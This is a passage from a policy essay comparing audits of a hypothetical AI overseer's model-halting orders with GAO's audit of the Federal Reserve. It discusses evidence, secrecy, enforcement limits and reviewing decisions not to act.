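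The overseer could also make testable forecasts, such as the chance that a second laboratory will reproduce a test result within a week. A few dozen of these would be better evidence of its judgment than five halts. The updated FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal that Bureau of AI describes, would widen incident reporting and penalize near misses. The reports would add to the evidence, although the penalties might discourage companies from admitting near misses.

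### Where the comparison with the Fed breaks down

A loan gives auditors much better evidence than a halt does. By 2011 GAO could see whether borrowers had repaid and compare thousands of loans with the published terms. Repayment did not prove that a loan had been wise, but auditors would have seen a default. An AI overseer might issue two halts in five years, each for a different reason, which is far too few for that kind of comparison.

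The criteria for judging AI risks are also less settled. The Fed could check collateral against a table of haircuts and market prices, but nobody has an equivalent table for the danger of an AI model. Even a detailed definition can be unclear in an unusual case. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means simulated attacks in a controlled environment. The Hugging Face incident began in a test and then damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act would cover such an incident.

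Much of the evidence may have to stay secret for longer than the borrowers' names did. The Fed could publish those names once the danger of a run had passed, but a description of how a model could attack a power grid may remain dangerous for years. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies gave the department would also be exempt from freedom of information laws. A public report might therefore contain the order's date, legal basis and any breaches, with the test details in a classified annex for the panel and a congressional committee.

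An AI overseer is easier to check than the Fed in one respect, because a halted company has lawyers and a strong reason to sue, while borrowers had no reason to complain about an emergency loan. A court may therefore examine the order within days, but it would mainly hear about the harm to that company. In the hypothetical case, Company B benefits from its rival's absence and has no reason to ask why its own model stayed online, so an auditor would have to ask.

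A halt may also be hard to carry out. The California report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable copies of a model already running on outside servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The review of a halt should establish how many copies kept running, because an order that stopped half of them might have hurt law-abiding customers without removing much of the risk.

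### How deep should the audit go?

An AI overseer would be a new body, without the Fed's century of records or the many analysts who study each interest-rate decision. A single order could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Cato worries that a government could use the overseer's powers against a company it considers "too woke", and an audit of equal treatment is one of the few ways to find out whether this has happened. Experts are also scarce, and many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, so the overseer would probably hire from those companies and rely on their data. These are good reasons to let an auditor see everything, including the estimates and the arguments against the order.

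There is also a serious case for restraint in auditing these orders, because officials who expect blame for an unneeded halt may ask for one more test while a dangerous model stays online. The blame would also be lopsided, since a company that loses $280 million will complain to Congress, while people who escaped a disaster will never know about it. Monetary policy has a similar problem because the pain of higher interest rates comes before the benefit of lower inflation, but the problem is worse for an AI overseer because the public may never see the benefit of a halt.

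The fear of blame is a stronger reason to limit what reviewers may conclude and when they publish than to limit what they may see. An auditor with full access could preserve records from the first day but publish only after the halt ended. The auditor would report breaches of the law or of written rules and leave the risk estimate to the panel. If legislators list the permitted purposes of such an audit, as Congress did for the Fed, they should include the legal trigger and conflicts of interest, which subsection (f) leaves out.

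### Reviewing a decision not to act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would report to Congress only after issuing an order. Under the California plan, as UA.News describes it, an investigation would likewise follow each shutdown order. Neither would require a review when an overseer ignored a warning, so officials could avoid review by doing nothing, which is the wrong incentive for an emergency body. The 2011 audit had a similar gap because GAO examined the Fed's lending programs but not the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail.

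An overseer should log every formal warning it receives, its estimate of the risk, and its reason for acting or not acting. An auditor could examine every warning with an estimate above 5 percent and a random sample of the rest. The sample would help catch an official who wrote down 2 percent instead of 12 to avoid a halt. The auditor should also check for conflicts of interest, since an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to halt its model.

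These reviews need the same protection against hindsight. Suppose an overseer declines to halt a model on 20 occasions, each with a true 5 percent chance of disaster. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 64 percent. Each decision may have been reasonable, even though the public would understandably ask why nobody had stopped the model. The mistake may be a threshold that legislators set too high.
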